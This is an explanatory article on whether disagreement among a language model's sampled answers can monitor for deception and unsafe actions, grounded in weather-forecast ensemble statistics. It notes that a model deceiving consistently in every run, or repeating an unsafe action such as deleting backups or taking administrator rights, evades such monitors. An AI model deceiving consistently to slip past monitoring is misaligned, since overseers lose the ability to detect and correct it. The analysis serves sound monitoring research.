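# Disagreement among sampled reasoning chains as a monitor for AI misbehavior

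## What is measured, and what it is meant to warn of

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can respond to the same prompt in many ways. The strongest models first write a reasoning chain, a text in which they work towards an answer or an action, and this chain also varies from run to run. A disagreement monitor runs the model several times on the same prompt, measures how much the results differ, and treats a large difference as a warning. Researchers built such monitors mainly to catch false answers. The main question here is whether they also reliably warn that a model is deceiving someone or is about to do something unsafe.

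Disagreement among the samples is a useful warning of honest mistakes that vary from run to run, but it misses mistakes that a model repeats every time. Deception and unsafe action can also recur in every run, so agreement among the samples is poor evidence that they are absent.

### How one prompt yields many chains

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word). At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a random draw picks one. The model then computes new probabilities for the next position, with the chosen token now part of the context. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark for detectors of false output, write the probability of a whole response to a prompt Q as a product over its tokens a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on:

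P(response | Q) = P(a₁ | Q) × P(a₂ | Q, a₁) × P(a₃ | Q, a₁, a₂) × …

Each factor depends on all the tokens before it, so sampling a different token early on changes the probabilities of all later tokens. Two chains with the same opening sentence may end up using different methods.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, these stay the same at temperature 1, but become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at 0.5, and roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at 2. Higher temperatures produce more disagreement from the same model on the same question, so spreads measured at different temperatures are not comparable.

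Repeated runs at temperature 0 often differ, even though the model is set to always pick the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a large open model, asked 1,000 times at temperature 0 to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differ because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of addition, and that order changes with the number of requests the server is handling.

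Such small differences can grow in reasoning models. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at temperature 0 on twelve hardware configurations. In a common 16-bit number format, its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the configurations. The variation vanished with 32-bit arithmetic. In one example, the two leading tokens, "know" and "have", had probabilities of 49.75% and 43.91% in one run and 46.64% and 46.65% in another, which reversed their order. Yuan and colleagues warn that ignoring this numerical noise may lead people to overestimate the model's own uncertainty.

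Outside users have less and less control over the randomness of sampling. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that setting a temperature can produce an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page requires that temperature be set to 1.0 or left unset for that model. Microsoft has listed both temperature and token probabilities as unavailable for the OpenAI reasoning models it hosts. A monitor built outside the company that developed the model mostly has to work with samples drawn at that company's settings.

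### Measures of disagreement

A sample is one complete run of a model on a prompt. The samples for one prompt form an ensemble, and each sample is a member. The spread is how much the members differ. Suppose a model answers a question ten times, and seven samples give one answer, two give another, and one gives a third.

The majority share is the fraction of samples that give the most common answer, here 0.7. It is easy to read, but it ignores how the other three samples divide. Entropy takes the whole distribution into account. If pₖ is the share of samples that give answer k, then

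H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

and the three answers contribute 0.36, 0.46 and 0.33, for a total of about 1.16 bits. Ten identical answers give 0 bits and ten different ones give 3.32, the most that ten samples can reach. (Some papers use natural logarithms, which makes the numbers smaller by a constant factor. *HalluScan* (2026) divides by the maximum so that scores run from 0 to 1.)

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the usual measure of disagreement among numerical answers. It also works for categories if each answer is written as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the chosen option. The variance then equals 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the fraction of answers that are option k. This is also the chance that two answers drawn at random from the ensemble, with replacement, differ.

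| Split of ten samples | Majority share | Variance | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 7, 3 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 0.46 | 1.16 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.48 | 1.36 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The measures don't always rank cases the same way. An even split between two answers shows more disagreement than the 7-2-1 case by majority share and variance, but less by entropy.

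All of these are estimates from a few samples. A model that gives a deviating answer one time in ten will still produce ten identical samples about 35% of the time, so a measured entropy of 0 does not mean that the model has only one answer. Entropy estimated from a few samples is also too low on average. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) computes entropy over groups of eight samples and adds a standard correction for this bias.

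Free-text answers are harder to count than multiple-choice letters, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings but the same answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and computes the entropy over the groups. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if a second language model judges that each entails the other, given the question. Each new answer is compared with one member of every existing group and starts its own group if it matches none. A group's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its texts or, where the developer does not expose probabilities, the group's share of the samples. The simpler version performed about as well.

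The grouping requires judgement and can go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The procedure counted these as different meanings, so it measured uncertainty where there was hardly any.

### Answers, actions and reasoning

Disagreement can be measured at several places in a run, and the results may differ. For question answering, the natural place is the final answer. When a model acts by editing files or running commands, someone has to decide what counts as the same action. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, had models repair software and recorded which of the project's automated tests each repair passed. Two repairs with quite different code count as equal on this measure if they pass the same tests. For open-ended questions about safety,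 they converted each answer, without its reasoning, into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning) and computed the variance of the embeddings.

Disagreement can also be measured by comparing embeddings of the reasoning itself, but this requires some care. Sakai and colleagues drew 128 chains per question from a small model and found that chains on the same question looked nearly identical because they all discussed the same subject. Their similarities ranged from 0.88 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Differences appeared only after the researchers subtracted the average embedding for that question, which widened the range to between −0.68 and 0.64.

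One philosophy question in their data shows that chains can reach the same answer through very different reasoning. They divided the 128 chains into sixteen groups of eight. Ten groups favored the wrong answer and six the right one. The six groups used similar reasoning, with an average similarity of 0.52. The ten used almost unrelated reasoning (0.05), which was on average closer to that of the six (0.20) than to one another's. A monitor that counts answers would have reported a fairly solid majority. Chains with similar reasoning can also reach different answers. For example, two chains can match line by line until an arithmetic error near the end of one changes its result.

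### Error, deception and unsafe action

Misbehavior here means deception or unsafe action, as distinct from honest error. An error is an answer that differs from the truth. A deceptive answer is false or misleading although the model could have given the true one, and it serves some aim, such as a higher reward. An unsafe action, such as deleting a backup or obtaining administrator rights that the task does not require, may involve no false statement.

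Disagreement can be expected to track error because a model without the relevant knowledge has no basis for answering consistently. Farquhar and colleagues call the result a confabulation, meaning a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, in that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighboring one. They distinguish confabulations from falsehoods with other sources, including misconceptions learned from training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and lies in pursuit of a reward, and write that semantic entropy does not directly address these.

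Deception doesn't have to make a model's answers vary the way ignorance tends to. A model that has the true answer available and has learned to give a particular false one can give it every time. It can also repeat a harmful action that follows from a stable goal. Hägele and colleagues divide a model's error into bias, which repeats across samples, and variance, which changes, and call the fraction due to variance error-incoherence. Consistent pursuit of a wrong goal shows up as bias, which a disagreement monitor doesn't measure. The monitor measures only variance, which corresponds to failures more like industrial accidents.

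The score is highest when a model misbehaves in half of its runs, and beyond that point more frequent misbehavior lowers it. If a model takes an unsafe action in one run out of ten, the entropy over "safe" and "unsafe" is 0.47 bits. It rises to its maximum of 1 bit at five in ten, then falls to 0.47 at nine in ten and 0 at ten in ten. High disagreement can also be harmless, as when ten requests for a short story yield ten different stories.

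### From a score to an alarm

A monitor assigns each case a score, such as the entropy, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad cases but produces more false alarms, which matter more when bad cases are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 agent runs are unsafe, and a threshold catches 8 of them while flagging 5% of the safe runs. The monitor then raises about 508 alarms, of which fewer than 2% are real.

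To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Farquhar and colleagues report an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy, which means that it orders about four in five such pairs correctly. Repeated errors limit the AUROC, because a bad case in which all samples agree has the lowest possible score and can at best tie with a good case. If a share s of the bad cases is of this kind, the AUROC cannot exceed 1 − s/2, which is 0.8 when s is 40%.

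A majority share is calibrated if it matches how often the majority answer is right. For example, among all the questions where the share is 0.7, the majority answer should be right 70% of the time. If majority answers are instead right 60% of the time when the share is 0.9 and 20% of the time when it is 0.5, the share still ranks answers usefully, but anyone who reads it as a probability will be badly overconfident.

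### Why the method appeals

Li and colleagues sort detectors by the access they need. White-box detectors use a model's internal activity, gray-box detectors use its token probabilities, and black-box detectors use only its text. Comparing samples is a black-box method, at least in its simpler forms, so it works on a commercial model that the user can query but not inspect.

Comparing answers or actions across samples also avoids a difficulty with monitors that read the reasoning chain. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), such monitors require that whenever a model carries out a harmful action that takes reasoning, the incriminating reasoning appears in the chain in a form the monitor can read. But *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined cases in which a misleading hint had influenced a model's answer, and in 11.8% of them neither the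 reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the influence. Comparing answers or actions does not require the chain to reveal such influences, or even access to the chain. This makes it usable when developers withhold the raw chain. OpenAI does not return raw reasoning through its programming interface, and Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that Claude Fable 5 returns only summaries. However, ten samples take roughly ten times as much computation as one, and monitoring actions also requires a way to compare the samples before any of them takes effect.

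Weather forecasters have relied on the same idea for decades. Because they cannot measure the present state of the atmosphere exactly, they run a forecast model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The more the runs diverge, the less confidence they place in the forecast. According to the American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Ensemble spread*, the spread is the average difference between the individual forecasts and their mean, and it is often used to predict the size of the forecast error. The rounding differences that make two reasoning chains diverge at temperature 0 are a close parallel to the varied starting conditions. Ordinary sampling is a looser parallel, because the varied starting conditions represent what forecasters don't know about the atmosphere, whereas the random draws in a language model come from the model's own probabilities, which may strongly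 favor a wrong answer. Forecasters also have the advantage of being able to check their forecasts against the actual weather.

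## Statistical theory: when spread can predict error

Most of the theory on when an ensemble's spread predicts its error comes from weather forecasting. The central requirement is that the truth behaves statistically like one more member of the ensemble. Forecasters try to build ensembles that meet this requirement, but sampling from a language model does not ensure it.

### The part of the error that samples share

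Suppose three samples answer a numerical question with 98, 100 and 102. Their spread is the same whether the true value is 100 or 150. If the true value is 150, the samples share nearly all of their error, and comparing them cannot reveal it.

*Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026), a study of neural networks that predict streamflow in rivers, states this as a formula. Its ensemble members are networks trained on the same data, but from different random starting weights and with the data in a different order. In any one case, the error of member m is

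error of m = B + dₘ

where B is the systematic error common to all members and dₘ is a random deviation with mean 0 and variance σ². The difference between members m and k is dₘ − dₖ, so B cancels. The expected squared error of one member is B² + σ², and that of the mean of n members is B² + σ²/n. Drawing more samples therefore shrinks the variance part of the error and leaves the bias part as it was. The expected variance among the members is σ² whatever the value of B.

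The same split into variance and squared bias works for categories written as zeros and ones. If a model gives three answers with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its variance is 0.46. If the most common answer is right, the squared bias is 0.14 and the total expected squared error is 0.60. If the answer with probability 0.2 is right, the squared bias is 1.14 and the total is 1.60. A disagreement monitor gives both cases the same score because the spread of answers is the same.

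Spread can still predict error if B is small, or if B tends to be large in the same cases as σ². For example, a model might be both more biased and more erratic on obscure topics. But neither condition follows from the algebra, so whether one holds has to be tested for the particular model and set of questions.

### The truth as one more member

The members of an ensemble are exchangeable if swapping their labels leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. A reliable ensemble meets a stronger condition, because the truth must also be exchangeable with the members. For example, if the observed temperature were mixed in with ten forecasts from a reliable ensemble every day, no statistical test over many days could pick it out.

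Exchangeability with the truth fixes how large the error should be on average. The simplest case is one where the n members and the truth are independent draws from the same distribution, with variance σ². The mean of the members then varies around the center of the distribution with variance σ²/n, and the truth varies around the same center with variance σ². The two are independent, so the variances add, and the expected squared error of the ensemble mean is

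σ² + σ²/n = ((n + 1)/n) × σ²

The expected ensemble variance, computed with n − 1 in the denominator, is σ², so the squared error should average 1.1 times the ensemble variance for ten members and 1.02 times for fifty.

In *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, Dirkson and Buehner (2025) derive the same relation from averages over many cases. They initially assume only that the members are exchangeable with one another. Over all cases, let each member have mean μₓ and variance σₓ², and let the truth have mean μᵧ and variance σᵧ². Let C be the covariance between two members and D the covariance between a member and the truth. The derivation has three steps.

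1. The expected ensemble variance is σₓ² − C, because variation that the members share from case to case does not separate them.
2. The squared error of the ensemble mean expands into the variance of that mean, plus the variance of the truth, minus twice their covariance, plus the squared difference of their averages. The variance of the ensemble mean is C + (σₓ² − C)/n. The expected squared error is therefore (σₓ² − C)/n + σᵧ² + C − 2D + (μₓ − μᵧ)².
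3. If the truth is exchangeable with the members, then μₓ = μᵧ, σₓ² = σᵧ² and C = D. The expression reduces to (σₓ² − C)/n + (σₓ² − C), which is (n + 1)/n times the expected ensemble variance.

The three equalities in the last step are the conditions for reliability "up to second order", meaning reliability judged only by averages, variances and covariances. First, each member must have the same average as the truth. Second, each member must vary as much from case to case as the truth does. This refers to variation in, say, one member's temperatures over a whole summer, not the spread among members on one day. Third, members must correlate with one another as strongly as they correlate with the truth. An overconfident ensemble typically fails the third condition because its members correlate more strongly with one another than with the truth.

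### Why a match on average proves little

Many forecasting centers check an ensemble by comparing its average variance with its average squared error. Dirkson and Buehner show that a reliable ensemble must pass this test but that an unreliable one can pass it too. Subtracting the expected squared error from (n + 1)/n times the expected ensemble variance gives

−(μₓ − μᵧ)² + (σₓ² − σᵧ²) − 2(C − D)

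This is 0 when all three conditions hold, but also whenever the three terms cancel, which they can do in infinitely many ways. Dirkson and Buehner simulated three such ensembles, each with fifty members and a truth with mean 0 and variance 1. The last two columns below follow from the formulas above.

| Flaw in the members | μₓ | σₓ² | C | D | Expected ensemble variance | Expected squared error |
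|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low, slightly too variable | −0.3 | 1.09 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.153 |
| Far too variable | 0 | 4.00 | 3.30 | 1.80 | 0.70 | 0.714 |
| Not variable enough | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.102 |

In every row the squared error is 1.02 times the variance, as it would be for a perfect ensemble of fifty members. Yet when the ensemble that varied far too much predicted something unusual, the truth usually lay among its least extreme members, while for the ensemble that varied too little, it lay among the most extreme. In both cases, errors in one kind of situation offset errors in another.

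Real forecasts can have the same flaw. Dirkson and Buehner examined five-day temperature forecasts from Canada's operational 20-member ensemble over two summer months. In the southeastern United States, the forecasts mostly varied far too much from day to day, but excess covariance among the members offset this, so spread matched error once the average bias was removed.

A mismatch between spread and error can also mislead. In another simulated example, the members vary twice as much as the truth (in standard deviation) and have a correlation of 0.9 both with one another and with the truth. The ensemble variance is then 0.4 and the squared error about 1.0, so the ensemble appears to need more spread. The right correction is to halve each member's departure from the long-run average, which reduces the variance to 0.1 and the squared error to about 0.1. Adding random noise could also make spread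 and error match, but it would make the members, which already vary too much, even more variable. Raising a language model's temperature until its average disagreement equals its average error carries the same risk.

The test on averages also doesn't show whether spread distinguishes one case from another. An ensemble with the same spread every day can meet all three conditions, but its spread can't be used to predict which days' forecasts will be wrong.

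### The ceiling on correlation

A monitor needs spread and error to rise and fall together, and an obvious test is to correlate them across cases. In 1993 the meteorologist P. L. Houtekamer showed that this correlation has an upper limit well below 1. Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, describe the model behind the result. It assumes a perfect ensemble, which gives the exact standard deviation σ of the distribution from which each day's error is drawn. σ varies from day to day, and ln σ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation b. A day with ln σ one standard deviation above its mean has 1.35 times the typical spread if b = 0.3, and 1.65 times if b = 0.5.

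The error on any day is σ × Z, where Z is a standard normal variable that does not depend on σ. The average of |Z| is √(2/π), about 0.80, and the average of Z² is 1. It follows that

- the covariance of σ and the absolute error is √(2/π) × Var(σ);
- the variance of the absolute error is mean(σ²) − (2/π) × mean(σ)².

The squared correlation is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances. With g = mean(σ)² / mean(σ²), this simplifies to (2/π)(1 − g) / (1 − (2/π)g). Hopson, Weiss and Webster, in *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill*, call g the governing ratio, since it alone sets the ceiling. For the log-normal spread in Houtekamer's model, g = exp(−b²), so

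correlation² = (2/π)(1 − exp(−b²)) / (1 − (2/π) exp(−b²))

The correlation is about 0.36 at b = 0.3 and about 0.53 at b = 0.5, the range that Grimit and Mass give as typical of real forecast ensembles. It is 0 when b is 0 and approaches √(2/π), about 0.80, as b grows. Even a perfect ensemble can therefore show a weak correlation if the cases differ little in difficulty.

The ceiling exists because spread estimates the expected size of the error, not the error in an individual case, as the American Meteorological Society's *Spread skill correlation* entry explains. A forecast with a wide spread can turn out exactly right by luck. Luck averages out over groups of cases, and when Hopson and colleagues sorted perfect forecasts into bins by spread and averaged the errors in each bin, the correlation between spread and average error came close to 1. So even a very good disagreement score is better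 at predicting how often a model fails on a group of prompts than whether it has failed on one of them.

For this reason, *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) recommends judging a measured correlation against its ceiling. Hopson and colleagues estimated the ceiling for rainfall forecasts over the Brahmaputra basin by letting one randomly chosen member stand in for the actual weather. It ranged from 0.49 to 0.68 across the four lead times they examined. The real forecasts had nearly equal correlations at two of these lead times, but 0.33 was about half of its ceiling of 0.68, while 0.36 was almost three quarters of its ceiling of 0.49.

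In *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, Whitaker and Loughe (1998) argue on statistical grounds that spread should predict error best when it is very large or very small compared with its usual value. A monitor that raises an alarm only when disagreement is unusually high therefore uses spread in a range where it should be most predictive.

Right-or-wrong answers have a similar limit. Suppose the majority share is 0.9 on half of a set of questions and 0.6 on the other half, and the shares are perfectly calibrated, so that 10% and 40% of the majority answers are wrong. A random wrong answer then comes from the low-share half 80% of the time, and a random right answer 40% of the time. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is 0.70. An AUROC well below 1, such as the average of 0.79 for semantic entropy, could thus come entirely from chance, but it could also come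 from errors that the model repeats in every sample, and the AUROC alone cannot distinguish these causes.

The best measure of spread depends on the kind of error. Grimit and Mass simulated 10,000 forecasts from a perfect 50-member ensemble with b = 0.5 and tested how well three measures of spread predicted forecast error. For the size of the error, variance improved on a constant prediction by 3.1%, entropy by 1.7% and the majority share by 1.2%. For whether the forecast fell into the right one of ten categories, the improvements were 10.3% for the majority share, 9.5% for entropy and 2.5% for variance. This favors entropy or the majority share for multiple-choice answers. Grimit and Mass add that both work less well with small ensembles, where they can take only a few different values.

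### What a few samples can show

The theory so far mostly assumes that the true spread is known, but a monitor has to estimate it from a few samples. If the model deviates in one run out of ten, ten samples will still all agree about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

Rare actions are even harder to catch. If a model takes an action with probability p in each run, it appears at least once in n runs with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

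| Probability per run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A developer who tests a task ten times has a 1% chance of seeing an action that has a one-in-a-thousand probability on each run. If users then run the same task a thousand times a day, the action is more likely than not to occur on the first day. Even a model that misbehaves in a quarter of its runs will show no misbehavior in ten runs about 6% of the time.

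Small ensembles also distort the relation between spread and error. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, simulated 200,000 forecasts with perfectly reliable ensembles, meaning that the members and the truth came from the same distribution. With 250 members, the slope of squared error against measured variance was close to 1, the value for a reliable ensemble of unlimited size. The slope became much flatter as the number of members fell to 11.

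The cause is selection. Measured variance equals true variance plus sampling noise, so the cases with the highest measured variance include many in which the members happened to differ more than usual. Their errors are smaller than the measured variance suggests. For the cases with the lowest measured variance the opposite holds. Spaeth and Roberts derive the expected slope for a reliable ensemble:

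slope = Var(true variance) / (Var(true variance) + Var(sampling noise))

The slope flattens most when the cases differ little in true variance, because most of the measured differences are then noise. The same formula applies to forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, with the true probability replacing the true variance.

Spaeth and Roberts applied it to ten-member forecasts of temperature four weeks ahead from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For temperatures in the middle third of their usual range, the slope of observed frequency against forecast probability was 0.128. The value expected from the small ensemble alone was also 0.128, so a slope this close to zero is not evidence that the forecasts failed. For the upper third, the measured slope was 0.592 and the expected one 0.586.

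More members make the forecasts more informative. In a smaller set of forecasts for the middle third, 90% of the probabilities from ten members lay between 10% and 60%, but they corresponded to observed frequencies of only 27% to 34%. With 100 members, the range of probabilities narrowed to 19% to 41%, while the range of observed frequencies widened to 23% to 36%. Much of the variation in the ten-member probabilities was noise. Kolczynski, Stauffer and colleagues found the same effect in earlier simulations, reported in *Ensemble-Derived Estimation of Wind Uncertainty Using a Linear Variance Calibration*. Their perfect 20-member ensembles gave a slope of about 0.72 instead of 1, and recovering the true slope took more than 200 members.

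Tests of language models often use about ten samples, so the effect matters for them too. Suppose a model's probability of answering "yes" varies across questions around an average of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and "yes" is right exactly as often as that probability implies. The slope relating the share of "yes" answers to how often "yes" is right would be about 0.29 with ten samples per question and 0.81 with a hundred. Someone who saw only the 0.29 might wrongly conclude that the model's disagreement carries almost no information. The correction is easy to apply because it requires only the samples, not the right answers, but it does not improve the monitor itself, whose scores remain noisy.

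### From weather ensembles to language models

Samples from a language model automatically meet half of the requirement: they are exchangeable with one another, because each is a fresh random draw from the same model with the same prompt and settings. But sampling does not ensure that the right answer is a draw from the same distribution, because the right answer depends on the facts rather than the model's probabilities.

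Even forecasters, who build ensembles to represent their uncertainty, often end up with too little spread. *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus, 2026) studies this problem in a simple set of equations that imitates an atmosphere with large, slow motions and small, fast ones. The forecast model replaced the small motions with a fitted formula. One way to create spread was to vary the formula's coefficients within their statistical uncertainty, but the researchers had so much data that this uncertainty almost vanished. The formula still left out the variability of the small motions. Adding random terms for that variability, especially terms that persisted over time, made the spread grow faster and match the error better.

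Likewise, random variation in language models helps only if it enters where the errors arise. Sampling varies the choice of tokens, so if a model has learned a false claim from its training data and assigns it a probability near 1, new samples will repeat it.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, and its probabilities come to match the frequencies in that text. If the text is mostly accurate, the right answer should then behave like another sample from the model. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) develops a theory along these lines, which predicts that models that have only been pretrained are calibrated when they answer without a reasoning chain. Tests on four question sets, with models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, supported this prediction, and even the smallest models were well calibrated.

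The theory also predicts that later training and reasoning chains can break the match between an answer's share of the samples and its chance of being right, and the tests found poor calibration on mathematics problems when models wrote chains first. Poorly calibrated models can be underconfident. The most common answer can be right almost every time while its share stays well below 100%, so disagreement overstates the risk of error. Still, the theory gives little assurance about the strongest current models, because they have had much further training and reason before they answer.

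Developers can also try to train a model so that agreement among its sampled answers predicts correctness. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a method that samples several answers to each question and rewards the model both for correctness and for agreement that tracks it. The method needs a reference answer for every training question. A version for deception would instead need a reliable record of when the model was being honest.

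The share of samples that give the majority answer can serve as the probability that this answer is right only if the right answer behaves like another sample, at least closely enough for the share to be calibrated. Ranking answers from safer to riskier requires only that majority answers be wrong more often as disagreement grows. Self-consistent errors, the wrong answers that a model gives in every sample, make both uses less reliable. Adding samples from other models removes such errors only if those models do not share them.

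Disagreement among samples can reveal deception only if some of the samples give the honest answer. Suppose a model gives a particular deceptive answer with probability q and the honest answer with probability 1 − q. The expected squared error relative to the honest answer is 2q, of which 2q² is bias and 2q(1 − q) is variance. The fraction due to variance, or error-incoherence, is therefore 1 − q. It is 90% for a model that deceives in one run out of ten but only 10% for a model that deceives in nine out of ten, so the monitor misses a larger share of the error as deception becomes more frequent.

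Deceptive answers must also vary more than honest answers to similar questions. If an honest model's samples typically split nine to one over a harmless detail, their variance is 0.18. A model that deceives in 95% of its runs has a variance of 0.095, so a monitor would rate the deceptive model as more trustworthy.

Disagreement can reveal unsafe actions only if similar conditions hold for each task. The unsafe action must appear in some of the available runs but not all of them. The comparison must also distinguish unsafe actions from safe ones, and safe runs must vary less than a mix of safe and unsafe runs. This last condition is hard to meet because many tasks have several safe solutions. An agent that has to free up disk space might delete temporary files in one run, compress old logs in another and remove unused software in a third, so disagreement would be high even though every run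 was harmless.

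## Weather forecasts checked against what happened

Since the 1980s, meteorologists have compared the spread of real forecast ensembles with the errors that followed. Forecasts are right much more often when the ensemble members agree than when they differ. But spread only loosely predicts the error of a single forecast, and all the members can agree and still be wrong.

### Sorting forecasts by agreement

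*On the Ability of Ensembles to Distinguish Between Forecasts* (Toth, Zhu and Marchok, 2000) is the weather study that comes closest to counting votes among a language model's samples. It used ensemble forecasts that the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) issued from March to May 1997. The ensemble had 14 members, each a forecast started from a slightly different estimate of the current atmosphere. The study examined forecasts of the altitude at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals (hPa), roughly half its value at sea level. Maps of this altitude show the large-scale airflow about five and a half kilometers up.

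Toth and colleagues divided the possible altitudes into ten bins at each point of a grid covering most of the Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics. Past altitudes for that place and month had fallen into each bin equally often, so a random guess would be right 10% of the time. They then counted how many of the 14 members fell into the fullest bin. This count, called the mode population, is always at least 2 because there are more members than bins. Dividing it by 14 gives the majority share. They then took the 10–15% of cases with the highest counts and the 10–15% with the lowest, and checked how often the actual altitude lay in the fullest bin in each group.

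| Days ahead | Most agreement | Average forecast | Least agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 65% | 36% |
| 4 | 71% | 34% | 17% |
| 12 | 35% | 15% | 11% |

The middle column gives the success rate of a single, more detailed forecast across all cases. A one-day forecast with little agreement was about as reliable as an average four-day forecast, or as a twelve-day forecast with a lot of agreement. Someone with only the single forecast would have trusted all one-day forecasts equally.

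The same spread can be unusually small for one forecast and unusually large for another. In late January 1999, the NCEP ensemble predicted a deep low over the Gulf of Alaska nine days ahead, with a spread of about 6 hPa in sea-level pressure. That was half or less of the usual spread at nine days, and the predicted central pressure turned out to be only a few hPa off. The ensemble also had a spread of about 6 hPa for a low off the west coast of the United States only 12 hours ahead, which was up to three times the usual value. For that low, a forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) differed from the NCEP forecast by up to 5 hPa. Toth and colleagues therefore proposed ranking each case against the agreement seen over the previous 30 days at the same lead time. A monitor for language models probably needs a similar comparison, since an entropy of 1 bit may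 be normal for a hard mathematics problem but alarming for a simple factual question.

### Counting members works better than variance

Ziehmann (2001), in *Skill prediction of local weather forecasts based on the ECMWF ensemble*, applied the method to weather on the ground, which is harder to predict than air flow higher in the atmosphere. The study used two years of 50-member ECMWF forecasts of temperature and wind speed for 30 German weather stations. In the main example, five-day temperature forecasts for Dresden, the correlation between the ensemble's standard deviation and the size of the forecast error was only about 0.3. Nearly the whole range of errors occurred at most levels of spread, and only the smallest spreads were a fairly dependable sign of small errors.

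Counting how many ensemble members fell into each of ten equally likely temperature bins gave a clearer result. The fullest bin contained the actual temperature in about 28% of all five-day forecasts, but in about 45% of the tenth of forecasts with the most members in that bin (the highest "mode population"). Ziehmann compared six measures in this way. Mode population, entropy and the members' average distance from the fullest bin were best at separating good forecasts from bad ones. The number of occupied bins did less well, the standard deviation did worse still, and the number of distinct large-scale weather patterns in the ensemble was almost useless.

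Part of the advantage of mode population and entropy over standard deviation comes from the bins, which are narrow near the usual temperature and wide at the extremes. Spread and error both tend to be larger at the extremes, and counting forecasts by bin corrects for this, while a plain standard deviation does not. Ziehmann notes that the standard deviation might have done better with a seasonal adjustment. The test also defined success as landing in the right bin, which favors measures that use the same bins. Still, most tests of language models also record whether an answer is right or wrong, so the weather results support using mode population and entropy, the measures researchers most often apply to sampled answers.

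Five-day forecasts ranked in the top tenth for agreement only if more than 35 of the 50 ensemble members (over 70%) fell in one bin. The fullest bin was right only about 45% of the time in these cases, so the results do not support reading the majority share as the probability that the majority is right.

Ziehmann tested how much of the shortfall was due to flaws in the forecasting system by repeating the analysis with a randomly chosen member in place of the observed temperature. Because this "perfect-model" test treats a member as the truth, a bin that holds over 70% of the members must be right over 70% of the time. The gap of at least 25 percentage points therefore reflects errors that the members shared or uncertainty that they did not represent. In this test, the cases with the least agreement also stood out more clearly from the average.

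For wind speed, the perfect-model results were about as good as for temperature, but the results against real observations were worse, even after a correction for average bias. Agreement among the members was less informative where the model was poorer. This was also true at the Wendelstein, a mountain station at 1,832 meters, where the temperature forecasts had a large systematic error and agreement became useful only after that error was corrected.

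### How closely spread tracks error

The correlation of 0.3 for Dresden is at the low end of what other studies found. Grimit and Mass list more than a dozen studies, of everything from hurricane tracks to thunderstorm rainfall, and report that correlations generally do not exceed 0.6 to 0.7. This is partly because even a perfect ensemble can't exceed a certain correlation.

The forecasts also support two of the theory's predictions. The first is that spread is most useful where it changes a lot from case to case. NOAA's *The relationship between spread and skill in the operational NCEP ensemble forecasts* reports that two winters of forecasts confirmed this, and Whitaker and Loughe found that spread and error in NCEP's operational ensemble were more strongly related in regions where spread varied more from day to day. The second is that spread is most informative when it is extreme. In Ziehmann's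 Dresden data, medium spread gave no information about the size of the error, but when spread was small, errors two to three days ahead fell into the smallest third about 45% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Whitaker and Loughe caution that it takes many past cases to establish what counts as extreme at a given place.

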